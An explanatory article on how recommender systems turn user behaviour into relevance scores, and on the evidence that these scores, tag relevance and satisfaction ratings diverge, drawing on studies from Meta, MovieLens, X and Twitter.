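# Learned relevance scores and user satisfaction in recommender systems

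## How a recommender turns behaviour into scores

A recommender system is software that picks items for a user from a large stock and puts them in order. The items may be short videos, posts, songs, films or goods for sale. YouTube, Instagram, X and Disney+ all run such systems. The system computes a number, called the relevance score, for each pair of user and item, and sorts the items by it. On most large platforms, the score comes from predicting how likely the user is to click, keep watching, like or share.

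Such a forecast can be correct without reflecting what the user thought of the item. Suppose a woman watches a ninety-second video about a storage unit bought unopened at auction. The narrator keeps promising to show what is inside. She watches to the end, the unit holds old magazines, and when the app asks whether the video was worth her time, she answers no. The platform now has two records of the same event. The completed view is a behavioural signal, a user action that the system records. Her answer is a satisfaction rating, a user's explicit judgement of an item. For nearly all viewers, the platform has only the completed view because the app never asks them the question.

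*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes three YouTube Shorts viewers with identical watch data. All three finish a long video, but one then scrolls on, another likes it and the third presses dislike. A short view is also ambiguous, since it may mean dislike, quick satisfaction or a search for something else. The same watch time can imply different levels of interest in a short video and a long one, while the share of the video watched tends to favour short ones.

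### Implicit and explicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user states, such as a star rating or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which somebody has to infer a judgement. *Are We Solving a Well-Defined Problem?* (Sun, 2025) gives the examples of listening to a song, buying a watch and staying at a hotel. Usage varies for likes. Chang and colleagues count likes and dislikes as explicit actions, but a like is still a behavioural signal, because the system records a tap without asking the user what the item was worth.

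Platforms rely on implicit feedback mainly because they have so much of it and it costs them almost nothing. Every view produces a watch time, even if the viewer offers no opinion, whereas a survey takes up space in the feed and tries the viewer's patience. Facebook Reels asks a single question in a random share of each day's viewing sessions, having users rate from 1 to 5 how well the video matches their interests. Meta reported in January 2026 that this produces thousands of answers a day, and called such data "extremely sparse". Ziv Epstein, who led a study of X's feed at Stanford, similarly says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms use engagement because it is easy to measure.

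Users rarely express disapproval, even when it takes only one tap. YouTube Shorts' existing ranking model scored 0.0038 for dislikes on PR-AUC, a common accuracy measure, compared with 0.69 for completed views. Random guessing would score roughly the share of views that drew a dislike, so that share was probably below one in 250 in the test data.

The field began with ratings. As Sun recounts, an influential early survey by Gediminas Adomavicius and Alexander Tuzhilin defined recommendation as finding, for each user u, the item i with the highest utility r(u, i), meaning its usefulness to that user. The survey noted that a rating usually represents this utility. In later work implicit feedback became far more common, and researchers often inferred utility from whether the user had interacted with the item at all. Sun holds that this change affects how one models the data and chooses what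 to optimise in training, while the core problem stays the same. The formula did stay the same, but r was now often based on what users did with an item instead of what they said about it.

### From a large stock to a short list

Large platforms hold too many items to run their best model on each one, so they narrow the choice in stages. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, covers the page where Instagram users find new photos and videos. A retrieval stage fetches up to 1,500 candidates, an early ranking stage keeps the best 100, and a larger model ranks those. X's For You feed uses a similar process. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, worked backwards through the code that X published in 2025 and describe a first stage that gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere.

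Retrieval often uses a "two-tower" model, which Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes. One neural network turns information about the user into a list of numbers (an embedding), and a second does the same for each item. Engineers train the two networks together so that a user's embedding lies close to those of items the user engages with, for example by liking them. The platform can compute the item embeddings in advance, so when the user opens the page, it only has to compute the user's embedding and look up the nearest items. This is fast, but the model cannot use facts about the user and the item in combination, which are usually the most informative.

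Behaviour therefore affects the list well before the main ranker runs. In the 2023 design, the early ranker was trained to predict whether the heavier model would place an item among its top results. An item that people would rate highly but seldom click can drop out at either stage, so the main ranker never scores it.

### Predicting several behaviours

For each item that remains, the main ranker estimates the probability of many different actions. The repository that X released in May 2026 lists fifteen, including a like, a reply, a repost, a click, a pause on the post and a follow of its author. Four of the fifteen are signs of displeasure: pressing "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post. Instagram's list is longer and more detailed. It includes the chance that the user will watch more than 95% of a video, leave a reel within three seconds, or save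 a post. It also includes the chance that the user would click "Interested" if the app offered that choice below a reel, which comes close to a satisfaction rating.

Services for films and series work in a similar way. *DRanker* (2026) describes a ranker for the Disney+ homepage, one of whose two outputs estimates the chance that the user will engage with a title. Its training shows how behaviour enters the score. For each past pairing of user and title, the label y is 1 if the user engaged and 0 if not. The model outputs a probability p, and training adjusts the model so as to reduce the average value of

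−[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

If the user did engage, a forecast of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this error and a forecast of 0.1 adds 2.30. The model improves as its forecasts get closer to what users did. Users' opinions of a title affect the error only through their actions. The output is not a true probability here, because the engineers draw many of the zeros at random from the catalogue. It is used to rank titles, not to estimate how often people will engage with them.

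### The weighted sum

A ranked list needs one number per item, and the usual way to get it is to add up the predictions with weights:

S(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(u, i)

Here pₖ(u, i) is the predicted probability that user u takes action k on item i, wₖ is the weight the platform gives that action, and S is the relevance score. Unwelcome actions have negative weights. Meta's formula for Explore adds the weighted probabilities of a click and a like, then subtracts the weighted probability that the user asks to see less. X uses the same form and calls the result a relevance score, though "relevance" has other meanings elsewhere in the field. This type of score is predicted engagement, meaning the expected chance or amount of behavioural signals.

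Take the storage-unit video and a lesson in bicycle repair. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Weight | Video A: storage unit | Video B: bicycle repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user watches to the end | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Chance of a like | 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Chance of a share | 4 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Chance of "not interested" | −10 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| **Relevance score** | | **0.96** | **0.71** |
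| Average satisfaction rating (1 to 5) | | 2.4 | 4.3 |

Video A scores 0.80 + 0.10 + 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.96. Video B scores 0.40 + 0.24 + 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.71. Video A therefore ranks first, although viewers rate it almost two points lower. This can happen even if all eight forecast probabilities are exactly right. A leads mostly because of completed views, which count the same whether the viewer is waiting for the door to open or learning to fix a chain.

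The order also depends on the weights. If the weight of a like rises from 2 to 6, A scores 1.16 and B scores 1.19, so the repair lesson moves to the top even though every prediction is unchanged. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the predictions, which are a forecasting task, from the weights, which are a judgement that the platform makes. Click predictions can be checked against recorded clicks, but the weights have no such record because, as *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (2025) points out, no label gives the right way to combine the predictions. The same paper reports that a model which predicted both watch time and interactions better in offline tests could, once in service, raise watch time and lower interactions.

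Engineers tune the weights by experiment. Meta wrote in 2023 that Instagram's engineers choose a goal metric, limit how far other metrics may fall, and run an automated search that tests settings on live traffic, sometimes for more than a month. Some newer systems drop fixed weights. *SaFRO* (2026), a system for short-video search, learns weights that vary with the user, the query and the candidate videos. Facebook Reels keeps a final formula but includes among its inputs a prediction of how the user would answer a survey.

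X is unusual in having published its weights. In its 2023 release, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to about 5 and left the like at 0.5, while a follow counted for about 4 and a share by copied link for about 20. Such figures date quickly. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (Mick), one user's reading of the public code from December 2026, already gives 0.708 for a like. Outsiders have sometimes had less information than this. In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out.

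Because the score is a weighted sum, any action can also stand in for any other at a fixed rate, which Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. With the 2023 weights, a gain of 27 percentage points in the chance of a like made up for a loss of one point in the chance of a reply. With the August 2026 weights, the rate is ten to one. A post that hardly anyone will reply to can therefore still rank high on likes and reposts. Changing the weights may not help much. Li and Gao simulated X's ranking and tried 2,083 sets of weights to shift exposure away from sources of low credibility, but 74.3% of the sets shifted it towards them. A rule that marked down posts with few predicted replies and quotes did better than any of the sets. The simulation measured the credibility of sources and had no satisfaction ratings, so it is stronger evidence about the weakness of re-weighting in general than about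 how satisfied users would be.

After sorting the list, platforms apply some final rules to remove posts that break their policies, lower the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and mix in advertisements.

### How the list produces new data

Users then react to what they see, and their reactions become training data. Meta wrote in 2023 that it could retrain the Explore rankers every hour. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes this as a loop from behaviour to data, to the algorithm, to exposure and back to behaviour, in which small early differences can grow large. If the storage-unit video tops many lists, it collects many more completed views. The repair lesson collects few signals of any kind, so the platform has little data on who would have liked it.

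The best-known evidence for this effect comes from MusicLab, an experiment that Lerman discusses. Participants listened to songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked the songs by earlier downloads. Songs with an early lead became more visible and drew more downloads. A few songs came to dominate, and popularity varied widely between identical copies of the site. A song's quality, measured in a control condition, predicted its success poorly. The site did not predict individual users' preferences, so a simple count of past behaviour is enough to start the loop.

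The two invented videos show only that an item can have a high relevance score and a low satisfaction rating. How far scores and ratings diverge for real users and items is an empirical question. There is some reason to expect a gap. In a study of 715 X users reported by Stanford HAI, posts at odds with a user's stated values were more likely to appear in the For You feed than posts in line with them. An average could also hide large differences. Lerman argues that feedback loops can turn small initial biases linked to prestige, gender or group membership into large inequalities, so the gap might be wider for some groups of users, for some creators, or for categories that people associate with one group, such as action films with men and romance with women. The remaining practical questions are how to measure such a gap when nobody can directly observe an item's true value to a user, and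 what a platform has to assume to correct it.

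## What relevance scores and satisfaction ratings measure

Researchers and platforms use the word "relevance" for at least three quantities, which makes it harder to tell whether relevance scores and satisfaction ratings disagree. On X, relevance means predicted engagement, a weighted forecast of clicks, likes and other actions. In research on film tags, it means how strongly a film shows some property, such as being violent or having a courtroom in it. In surveys, it can mean a user's own judgement that an item matches their interests.

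Predicted engagement varies with the user and the item. Tag relevance varies with the item and the property, and is the same for every user. The interest judgement, like predicted engagement, concerns one user and one item, but it comes from the user instead of a model, so it is a kind of satisfaction rating. A paper that compares "relevance" with "ratings" could therefore be comparing any of several pairs of measures, including two kinds of rating.

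### How MovieLens learns tag relevance

MovieLens is a film recommendation site run by GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota. Its users rate films with stars and attach short labels called tags, such as "atmospheric" or "courtroom". In 2012 Jesse Vig, Shilad Sen and John Riedl used these ratings and tags to build a table called the Tag Genome. It covers 9,734 films and 1,128 tags, according to GroupLens' *Tag Genome Data Set README*. Each entry is a score for how relevant a tag is to a film, from 0 (not relevant) to 1 (strongly relevant). A site can use these scores to let users ask for a film like one they know but with more drama or less comedy.

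Counting tags would not have been enough. A tag shows that somebody thought the label fitted, but not how well, a limitation that *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation* (2021) notes in its own test data from MovieLens. *DOCENT* (2021) also points out that a tag with no votes may still suit the film, and that some films have votes for both "funny" and "not funny".

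Vig, Sen and Riedl therefore surveyed MovieLens users, who rated how strongly a tag applied to films they had seen on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very strongly". The data GroupLens (2021) later released contain 58,903 answers from 679 users, including 7,740 answers of "not sure". The rest cover about 40,000 film-tag pairs, while the full table has more than ten million, so a model has to fill in nearly all of it.

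Kotkov, Maslov and Neovius (2021), in *Revisiting the Tag Relevance Prediction Problem*, describe how the model does this. For each pair it receives eight numbers:

- whether any user has applied the tag to the film
- how often the tag appears in the film's reviews on IMDb, a large film website, counted in two ways
- how close the tag is in meaning to the film's tags, and to the words in its reviews (two numbers)
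- the film's average star rating
- how similar the film's ratings are to those of films that carry the tag
- an estimate, from the other inputs, of whether somebody would have applied the tag.

A regression learns to combine these numbers into a score close to the survey answers, then scores the pairs that nobody judged. Kotkov and colleagues replaced the regression with TagDL, a small neural network that takes the same eight numbers plus the identity of the tag. They tested both on survey answers held back from training. Always guessing the average answer gave a mean error of 1.45 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.83 for the 2012 regression and 0.81 for TagDL. GroupLens has since used both methods for books, in its *Book Genome Dataset*.

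Tag relevance is less separate from satisfaction than its definition suggests, because two of its eight inputs come from star ratings. If a film's ratings fall, its relevance scores for some tags can change even though the film is the same. Low ratings are reasonable evidence that the tag "bad acting" applies. They should have little effect on the score for "western", but the method doesn't guarantee that.

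People also disagree about tags. Among the 5,942 film-tag pairs that more than one user had judged, Kotkov and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 0.74 points, with 0.71 for factual tags such as "dogs" and 0.87 for matters of opinion such as "awesome soundtrack". Glowacka, Kotkov and colleagues later surveyed 665 people for *Rating consistency is consistently underrated* (2022) and found that about 45% of judgements differed from the most common answer for the same film and tag. How easy the person had found the judgement was the most important factor. Even a score for a plain tag such as "robots" is therefore an estimate of what people would answer on average.

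### A western that few people enjoy

Imagine a cheap western with a saloon, a duel and wooden acting. Most people who see it dislike it. The numbers below are invented.

| | Fan of westerns | Viewer who avoids westerns |
|---|---|---|
| Tag relevance for "western" (0 to 1) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Predicted chance of a click | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Match with the viewer's interests (1 to 5) | 4 | 1 |
| Stars after watching (0.5 to 5) | 1.5 | never watched |

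All of these numbers can be correct at once. The fan clicks because the film is a western, agrees that westerns are an interest, and still thinks this one is bad. The tag relevance of 0.98 correctly describes what the film contains. It would be wrong only if a recommender used it as a sign that people will enjoy the film.

To recommend a film from a tag, a system needs at least one more number, which is how much the user likes westerns. Sen, Vig and Riedl (2009), in *Tagommenders*, inferred users' preferences for tags and used them to predict which films a user would like. But the two numbers together can still fail to predict a rating, since the fan in the table strongly prefers the tag and gives the film only 1.5 stars.

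Claims of bias also depend on what a relevance score measures. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2023), in *Maximizing Submodular Functions for Recommendation in the Presence of Biases*, compare relevance scores with star ratings for MovieLens films led by men and films led by others. If the scores measure content, a mismatch with the ratings may mean only that one set of films contains more action. A mismatch between star ratings and predicted clicks would need a different explanation.

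### Stars and survey questions

Ratings also differ from one another. MovieLens users rate films from half a star to five stars, in half-star steps, and GroupLens describes the rating as how much the user enjoyed watching the film. Users have normally seen the whole film and chosen to return to the site to rate it. Short-video platforms instead put a question in the feed, and the wording varies. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, compared three versions of the question, each with five possible answers.

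| Measure | Question | Answers range from | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth Your Time | "Was this video worth your time?" | "not at all" to "completely" | 76,263 |
| Interest Matching | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | "not at all" to "a great deal" | 58,872 |
| Retentive Relevance | "How likely or unlikely are you to return" to the app "to view more posts like this?" | "very unlikely" to "very likely" | 63,708 |

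A viewer can answer the three questions differently for the same video. The woman who watched the storage-unit video to the end may like auctions, so the video matches her interests even though it was not worth her time. Someone who has just learned to fix a bicycle chain may call the lesson completely worth the time but have no reason to look for another. The third question differs most from the others because users have to predict their own behaviour as well as judge what they have seen.

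None of the three measures wellbeing, which concerns how a person's life is going over weeks or months. No single video accounts for much of that. A user could find each of sixty one-minute videos worth watching and still regret spending an hour on them. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their question measures the value of one recommendation but not of the whole session, and that their results do not establish any longer-term value to users.

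### Meta's study of the intention to return

The team first tested the new question in interviews with eight people in the United States. Seven of the eight could reliably tell it apart from the other two questions. The surveys ran between December 2024 and January 2025 in 18 countries, in the video feed of a large social media platform that the paper does not name. The team ran each question separately under the same conditions. Each appeared over the feed immediately after a video, with a small playable copy of the video above it.

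The question appeared at random times and could follow a video that the user had skipped. This is a strength, because a survey of only people who finished a video would have mostly reached those who liked it. Users could still dismiss the question, and the researchers weighted the answers to adjust for differences between people who responded and people who did not.

The three measures are related but far from interchangeable. The researchers averaged each user's answers within a type of content, such as fashion or learning, and correlated the averages. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no linear relationship. Intention to return had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest match. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that each pair of measures has in common, about 40% and 34%. Averaging removes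 some of the randomness in single answers, so the correlations may well be weaker for individual users' ratings of single videos.

The pattern also varied by topic. For motivation, learning and do-it-yourself videos, the new measure was closer to "worth your time" (0.69) than to interest match (0.55). For celebrity, technology and fashion videos, it was closer to interest match (0.65) than to "worth your time" (0.51). A platform that switches questions may therefore change which topics score well, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

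The overlap with behavioural signals was much smaller. The researchers measured it using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are unrelated. The mutual information between intention to return and each engagement signal they tested was below 0.15. For comparison, a question with five equally common answers has an uncertainty of about 2.3 bits. A like or a long watch time is therefore weak evidence of how the user would answer. This may be partly because single answers are noisy. Several weak signals can still be informative in combination.

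#### Predicting who comes back

The researchers then tested how well each question predicted next-day retention. They counted a user as retained if the user returned the next day and watched more than a minimal number of recommended videos. The baseline model's inputs included the user's activity over the previous 28 days and on the same day, what the user did with the video, the topic, and the user's age group. The researchers added one survey answer at a time and checked whether the forecasts improved.

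Only intention to return significantly improved the forecasts, raising accuracy (the share of forecasts that were correct) from 78% to 83%. AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random user who returned above a random user who did not, rose from 0.830 to 0.860. Accuracy stayed at 78.0% with "worth your time" and was 78.2% with interest match. Among users with little recorded history, intention to return raised accuracy from 73% to 76% and AUC from 0.630 to 0.700. For these users, an answer of "very likely" added 8.3 percentage points to the forecast chance of a return, more than any like, share or comment did.

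#### The live experiment

A ranker needs a value for every video, but hardly any videos have survey answers, so the team trained a model to predict whether a user would give one of the two favourable answers or one of the two unfavourable ones. They left out neutral replies. The model's inputs included the platform's existing engagement forecasts, information about the video and signs of negative feedback. The ranker added a fixed bonus to a video's score when the predicted chance of a favourable answer was above 0.76. It subtracted a penalty when the chance was below 0.38, and the penalty grew as the chance fell. It left the score unchanged when the chance was between those thresholds.

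The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it would draw a favourable answer. For the lower threshold, they aimed for 60% unfavourable answers among the videos below it, which meant accepting that about two in five demotions would be wrong. Then, for 14 days, they compared users with the new ranking to users with the old one.

| Outcome | Change | 95% confidence interval |
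|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | 0.004 to 0.056 |
| Share of videos liked | +0.169 | 0.069 to 0.269 |
| Share of videos skipped | −0.188 | −0.273 to −0.103 |
| Communication between users | +0.052 | 0.013 to 0.091 |
| "Not interested" taps | −2.6 | −3.9 to −1.3 |
| Negative feedback overall | −1.527 | −1.622 to −1.432 |
| Content that users reported | −1.36 | −1.47 to −1.25 |
| Reports relative to likes | −0.825 | −0.900 to −0.750 |

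The paper gives the unit as a percentage change in one place and as percentage points in another. Sessions per user is a count, so only a percentage change makes sense for it, which would mean that 10,000 sessions became 10,003. The drops in reports and "not interested" taps are many times larger and are the best evidence here that users saw fewer videos they disliked.

### Whether a return visit shows satisfaction

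Bakhshi and colleagues judge the questions by how well they predict next-day retention, and their own easily does best. This is unsurprising, because their question is about whether users expect to come back. The other two are about the video, and their failure to predict a visit does not make them worse measures of what the user thought of it.

Habit is also a problem, because a person who opens the app every evening may answer "very likely" after almost any video. Adding one answer about one randomly chosen video to the models raised their accuracy by five percentage points. The answer probably reflects something stable about the user that the activity record had missed, such as how attached they are to the app, because single videos are unlikely to have changed that many people's plans for the next day. The larger rise in AUC among users with little history fits this explanation, since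 the baseline model had the least information about their habits.

The answers' correlations with the other questions shift by topic, so the answers must depend partly on the content. To separate the two influences, researchers could collect several answers from each user and check whether users are more likely to return after giving a more favourable answer than they usually do. The published models cannot do this because they use only one answer per user.

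Return visits are also an imperfect measure of satisfaction. People open an app because they are bored or because a friend has sent them something. The cyclist with the mended chain may be delighted but not return for a month. A platform has good commercial reasons to care about return visits, but a ranker trained to produce them would undervalue the repair lesson. The experiment's reported outcomes are all behavioural signals or automated measures of content quality. It could have tested satisfaction directly by asking users of both rankings whether their videos were worth their time.

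### Why ratings are not ground truth

A recommender should serve latent utility, the true value of an item to the user, which nobody can observe. Even a well-chosen satisfaction rating is only evidence about that value, so comparing a relevance score with a rating does not test the score against the truth.

#### Noise

People are inconsistent. Someone who gives a film four stars today may give it three next month without having seen it again. This sets a limit on how well any score can match ratings. Call the reliability ρ, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects stable differences and not chance. If the errors are random, then

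observed correlation = true correlation × √ρ

If ρ is 0.6, even a score that tracked latent utility perfectly would correlate with the ratings at only 0.77. Some of the divergence between any score and any set of ratings is therefore noise, and a study that ignores this will overstate the score's error. Random errors cancel out when many people rate the same item, so the average rating for a popular film is much steadier than one user's rating. The errors described next do not cancel out in this way.

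#### Who chooses to rate

People mostly rate things they chose to consume. Suppose a western would average 3.6 stars among a site's 100 fans of westerns and 2.0 among its other 900 users. If only the fans watch it, the site shows an average of 3.6, although the average over all users would be 2.16. The displayed average is a fair guide for fans, but a recommender that applied it to all users would badly overestimate how much they would like the film.

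Attitudes towards a group can also affect both what people choose to watch and how they rate it. *Leading Ladies, Lagging Ratings* (2025) argues that films with more women in visible roles tend to drive away male viewers, and that the men who still watch rate the films more harshly. The men who stay away leave no ratings, so if they would have been even harsher, the ratings understate how far men's opinions differ from women's.

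The people who vote are also self-selected. When Follows last analysed IMDb's data, men had cast 81.7% of the votes and people aged 30 to 44 had cast 45% (*How one-star and ten-star votes break IMDb's user score*). Follows adds that people who see a film early behave differently from those who see it late. Meta's random surveys avoid part of this problem because they include skipped videos, but they still cover only videos that the ranker had already selected.

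#### Prejudice

Many ratings of the 2016 remake of *Ghostbusters*, which had women in the leading roles, cannot have measured enjoyment. Days before the film opened in American cinemas, ScreenCrush's *‘Ghostbusters’ Haters Are Spamming IMDb With Low Ratings* reported that 1,564 IMDb users had given it 1 out of 10. The voters at that point included 1,865 men and 169 women. By 15 July, as the film opened, 9,640 men had given it an average of 3.8 and 2,030 women an average of 7.7, according to Loughrey's *Ghostbusters* in the Independent (2016). Loughrey linked the low votes to a long campaign against the film. Denver7 later reported a similar gap, with averages of 4.5 from more than 19,000 men and 8.1 from about 6,000 women.

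The timing of the ratings is better evidence of prejudice than the gap between men's and women's scores. Groups can have different tastes, and men also rated the first *Sex and the City* film lower than women did (4.7 versus 6.5). But people who rate a film before seeing it can't be reporting their experience of it. A few early voters may have attended preview screenings. Many of the 523 users who had given *Ghostbusters* a 10 by then may not have seen it either.

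Mehrotra and Vishnoi offer a simple formula for the damage. If a film's true average is v, and a fraction x of raters give it the lowest score of 1 out of prejudice, the average becomes

v(1 − x) + x

If 10% of raters vote 1 out of prejudice, a film worth 8 out of 10 drops to 7.3, and a film worth 3 drops to 2.8. The loss is x(v − 1), where x is the share of such raters and v is the film's true value, so the best films lose most. IMDb's overall score for *Ghostbusters* on 15 July was 4.3. If the true value had been the women's average of 7.7, about half of all raters would have had to vote this way to produce that score.

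Most cases are less extreme, which makes it harder to tell prejudice from taste. Stroube and Waguespack (2024), in *Status and consensus*, analysed 383 million film ratings and found that people agree less about films led by women than about films led by men. Maryland Today reports that men and women rated male-led films similarly, but men were more likely to give female-led films the worst scores. Those films might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment, described in Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Viewer Discretion Advised* (2024). They had ChatGPT write film plots and assigned the lead's gender at random, and the results confirmed the pattern.

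The experiment makes it likely that the lead's gender itself affects ratings, but it doesn't show whether a low rating reflects less enjoyment. A man may enjoy a story less when a woman leads it, or he may enjoy it just as much and mark it down anyway. In the first case his rating accurately reports his latent utility, however unfair the result is to the people who made the film. A recommender that has only star ratings can't distinguish the two cases. MovieLens also uses these ratings to compute tag relevance, so that score can reflect some of the prejudice too.

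Work done for a customer gives a clearer test, since whether a repair worked should not depend on the worker's race. Jun and colleagues studied a home-services platform for a 2025 paper in *Nature*, which they summarise in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work* reports that non-White workers averaged 4.72 stars and White workers 4.79 across nearly 70,000 ratings. The gap was small, but the platform used ratings to set pay, and non-White workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that White workers earned.

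The platform then replaced the stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down, without announcing the change in advance. Afterwards the researchers no longer found a racial gap in either ratings or income. They argue that five stars let customers mark good work slightly down, whereas thumbs make them choose between good and bad. In follow-up experiments, people who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-White workers lower ratings on the five-star scale. The effect was weaker with thumbs, and also when the researchers kept the stars but told participants to consider only whether the work was good or bad.

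The field result comes from one platform, and the study covered only male workers. Some of the change may also have occurred simply because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down scale can't record small differences. Murray reports for Rice University's business school that 85% of customers already gave five stars on the old scale, so most of the gap must have been between five stars and slightly fewer. Workers benefit either way, because their pay no longer depends on that difference. But it is a problem for anyone using ratings to check a recommender, because the same customers can appear biased on one scale and fair on another.

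## How closely behaviour tracks what users say they want

Ratings are an imperfect check on a recommender, but comparing them with behaviour shows whether people want more of what they click, watch and share. In most field studies the two agree, but only loosely, and they can disagree for particular kinds of content. In one experiment on Twitter (now X), the ranking algorithm picked political posts that users wanted less than the political ones they would have seen in date order.

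### Three forms of divergence

Scores and ratings can disagree in level, in the order of items, or mainly for certain kinds of content.

A divergence in level means the scores are too high or too low on average, once both measures are on the same scale. Suppose a platform counts every completed view as a satisfied viewer. If 80% of viewers finish a set of videos but only 50% say the videos were worth their time, the platform overstates satisfaction by 30 percentage points. If the error is the same for every video, it doesn't change the ranking, because every score shifts by the same amount. It matters when the platform uses the scores for something else, such as deciding whether a video is good enough to show at all.

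Scores and user ratings diverge in order when one item scores higher than another that users rate better. The table includes the storage unit and bicycle repair videos, along with two more invented ones.

| Video | Relevance score | Average satisfaction rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Storage unit | 0.96 | 2.4 |
| Bicycle repair | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| Celebrity quiz | 0.40 | 2.1 |
| Blurred concert clip | 0.15 | 1.3 |

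The correlation between the two columns is 0.58, and the scores put five of the six possible pairs in the right order. The one wrong pair is at the top, so a user with time for one video gets the storage unit instead of the bicycle lesson. Mistakes at the top of a list matter more than mistakes at the bottom, which few people reach. A researcher who reported only the correlation and the number of correct pairs would miss this and conclude that the ranker works fairly well.

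Divergence by content means the gap is larger for some kinds of item than for others. Suppose the scores of political posts are all 0.2 too high and all other scores are accurate. Each group will be in the right order on its own, but in a mixed feed, political posts will rank above others that the user would have preferred. An average over all posts could make this error look small.

### Evidence of broad agreement

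Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared the interests that users had selected in a mobile news app with their clicks over six months. For 77% of 698 users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because a single category drew 69% of all clicks in the app. When Park shuffled the lists of interests so that each user had somebody else's, the top category still matched for 62%.

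The match was much worse for the full range of a user's reading. Park took each user's three most-clicked categories and divided the number that were also stated interests by the number of distinct categories across the two lists. Someone who selects sport, business and science but mostly reads sport, crime and weather would score 0.20, because one of the five categories is on both lists. The average was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the shuffled lists.

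Part of this shortfall comes from the measure. A user who selects eight interests and clicks on only three of them can't score above 0.375, even if every click matches a selected interest. Many users had also clicked very little, and the average among those with at least ten clicks was 0.31. About two-thirds of clicks came from headline sections, where users don't pick a category first. Clicks in the category sections matched users' stated preferences more closely.

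Experience inside the platforms also supports the use of behavioural signals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with 18 experts, including staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods. Those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back, and the effects lasted for months or years. In experiments in 2020, such feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

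People would probably not keep returning for years to feeds full of things they disliked, so ranking by predicted engagement must select some content that they value. But return visits and time spent are also behaviour, and both can result from habit. To learn whether people want the posts that an engagement ranker selects, researchers have to ask them.

### The Twitter experiment

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 study of 806 Twitter users in the United States, recruited through an online work platform. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised timeline, which Twitter ranked mainly by predicted engagement. The extension covered the page while it worked so that participants did not see the tweets in advance.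 At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed.

Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, shown in random order with the timelines mixed together. They stated their preference about each tweet by answering "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it when they used Twitter. They also said whether the tweet was political, what emotions its author expressed and how it made them feel. For political tweets, they said how the tweet affected their view of people on each side. Participants completed 1,730 surveys in total, and some took part more than once.

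The table gives the difference between the engagement timeline and the chronological one in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary.

| Outcome | Engagement timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| User wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
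| Author expresses anger, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Reader feels angry, all tweets | +0.27 SD |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 SD |
| Tweet is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of their own political side | +0.08 SD |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 SD |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but users' overall preference for the engagement timeline's tweets was tiny. If answers followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.06 SD would mean that a random tweet from the engagement timeline would be rated above a random chronological one about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45 in 100. These figures are rough because the question had only three possible answers.

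Twitter's ranking had a much larger effect on behaviour than on users' opinions of the posts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with the ranked feed. An algorithm can therefore greatly increase how much people use a service without making them like the posts much more.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in a preprint with the same title, report that 62% of the political tweets in the engagement timeline expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. This fits the idea that anger draws reactions from people who would rather not see it, but the experiment did not test whether anger was the reason users wanted these tweets less.

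The chronological timeline is a demanding baseline because users had chosen to follow every account in it, so even a good ranker might have had little room for improvement. The researchers had no access to Twitter's scores, so they could not calculate how well each tweet's score matched the user's answer. They measured only whether the top-ranked posts were better than the latest ones. The result for political tweets is more striking because the ranker did worse than the baseline, which a ranker with no information about preferences should have matched.

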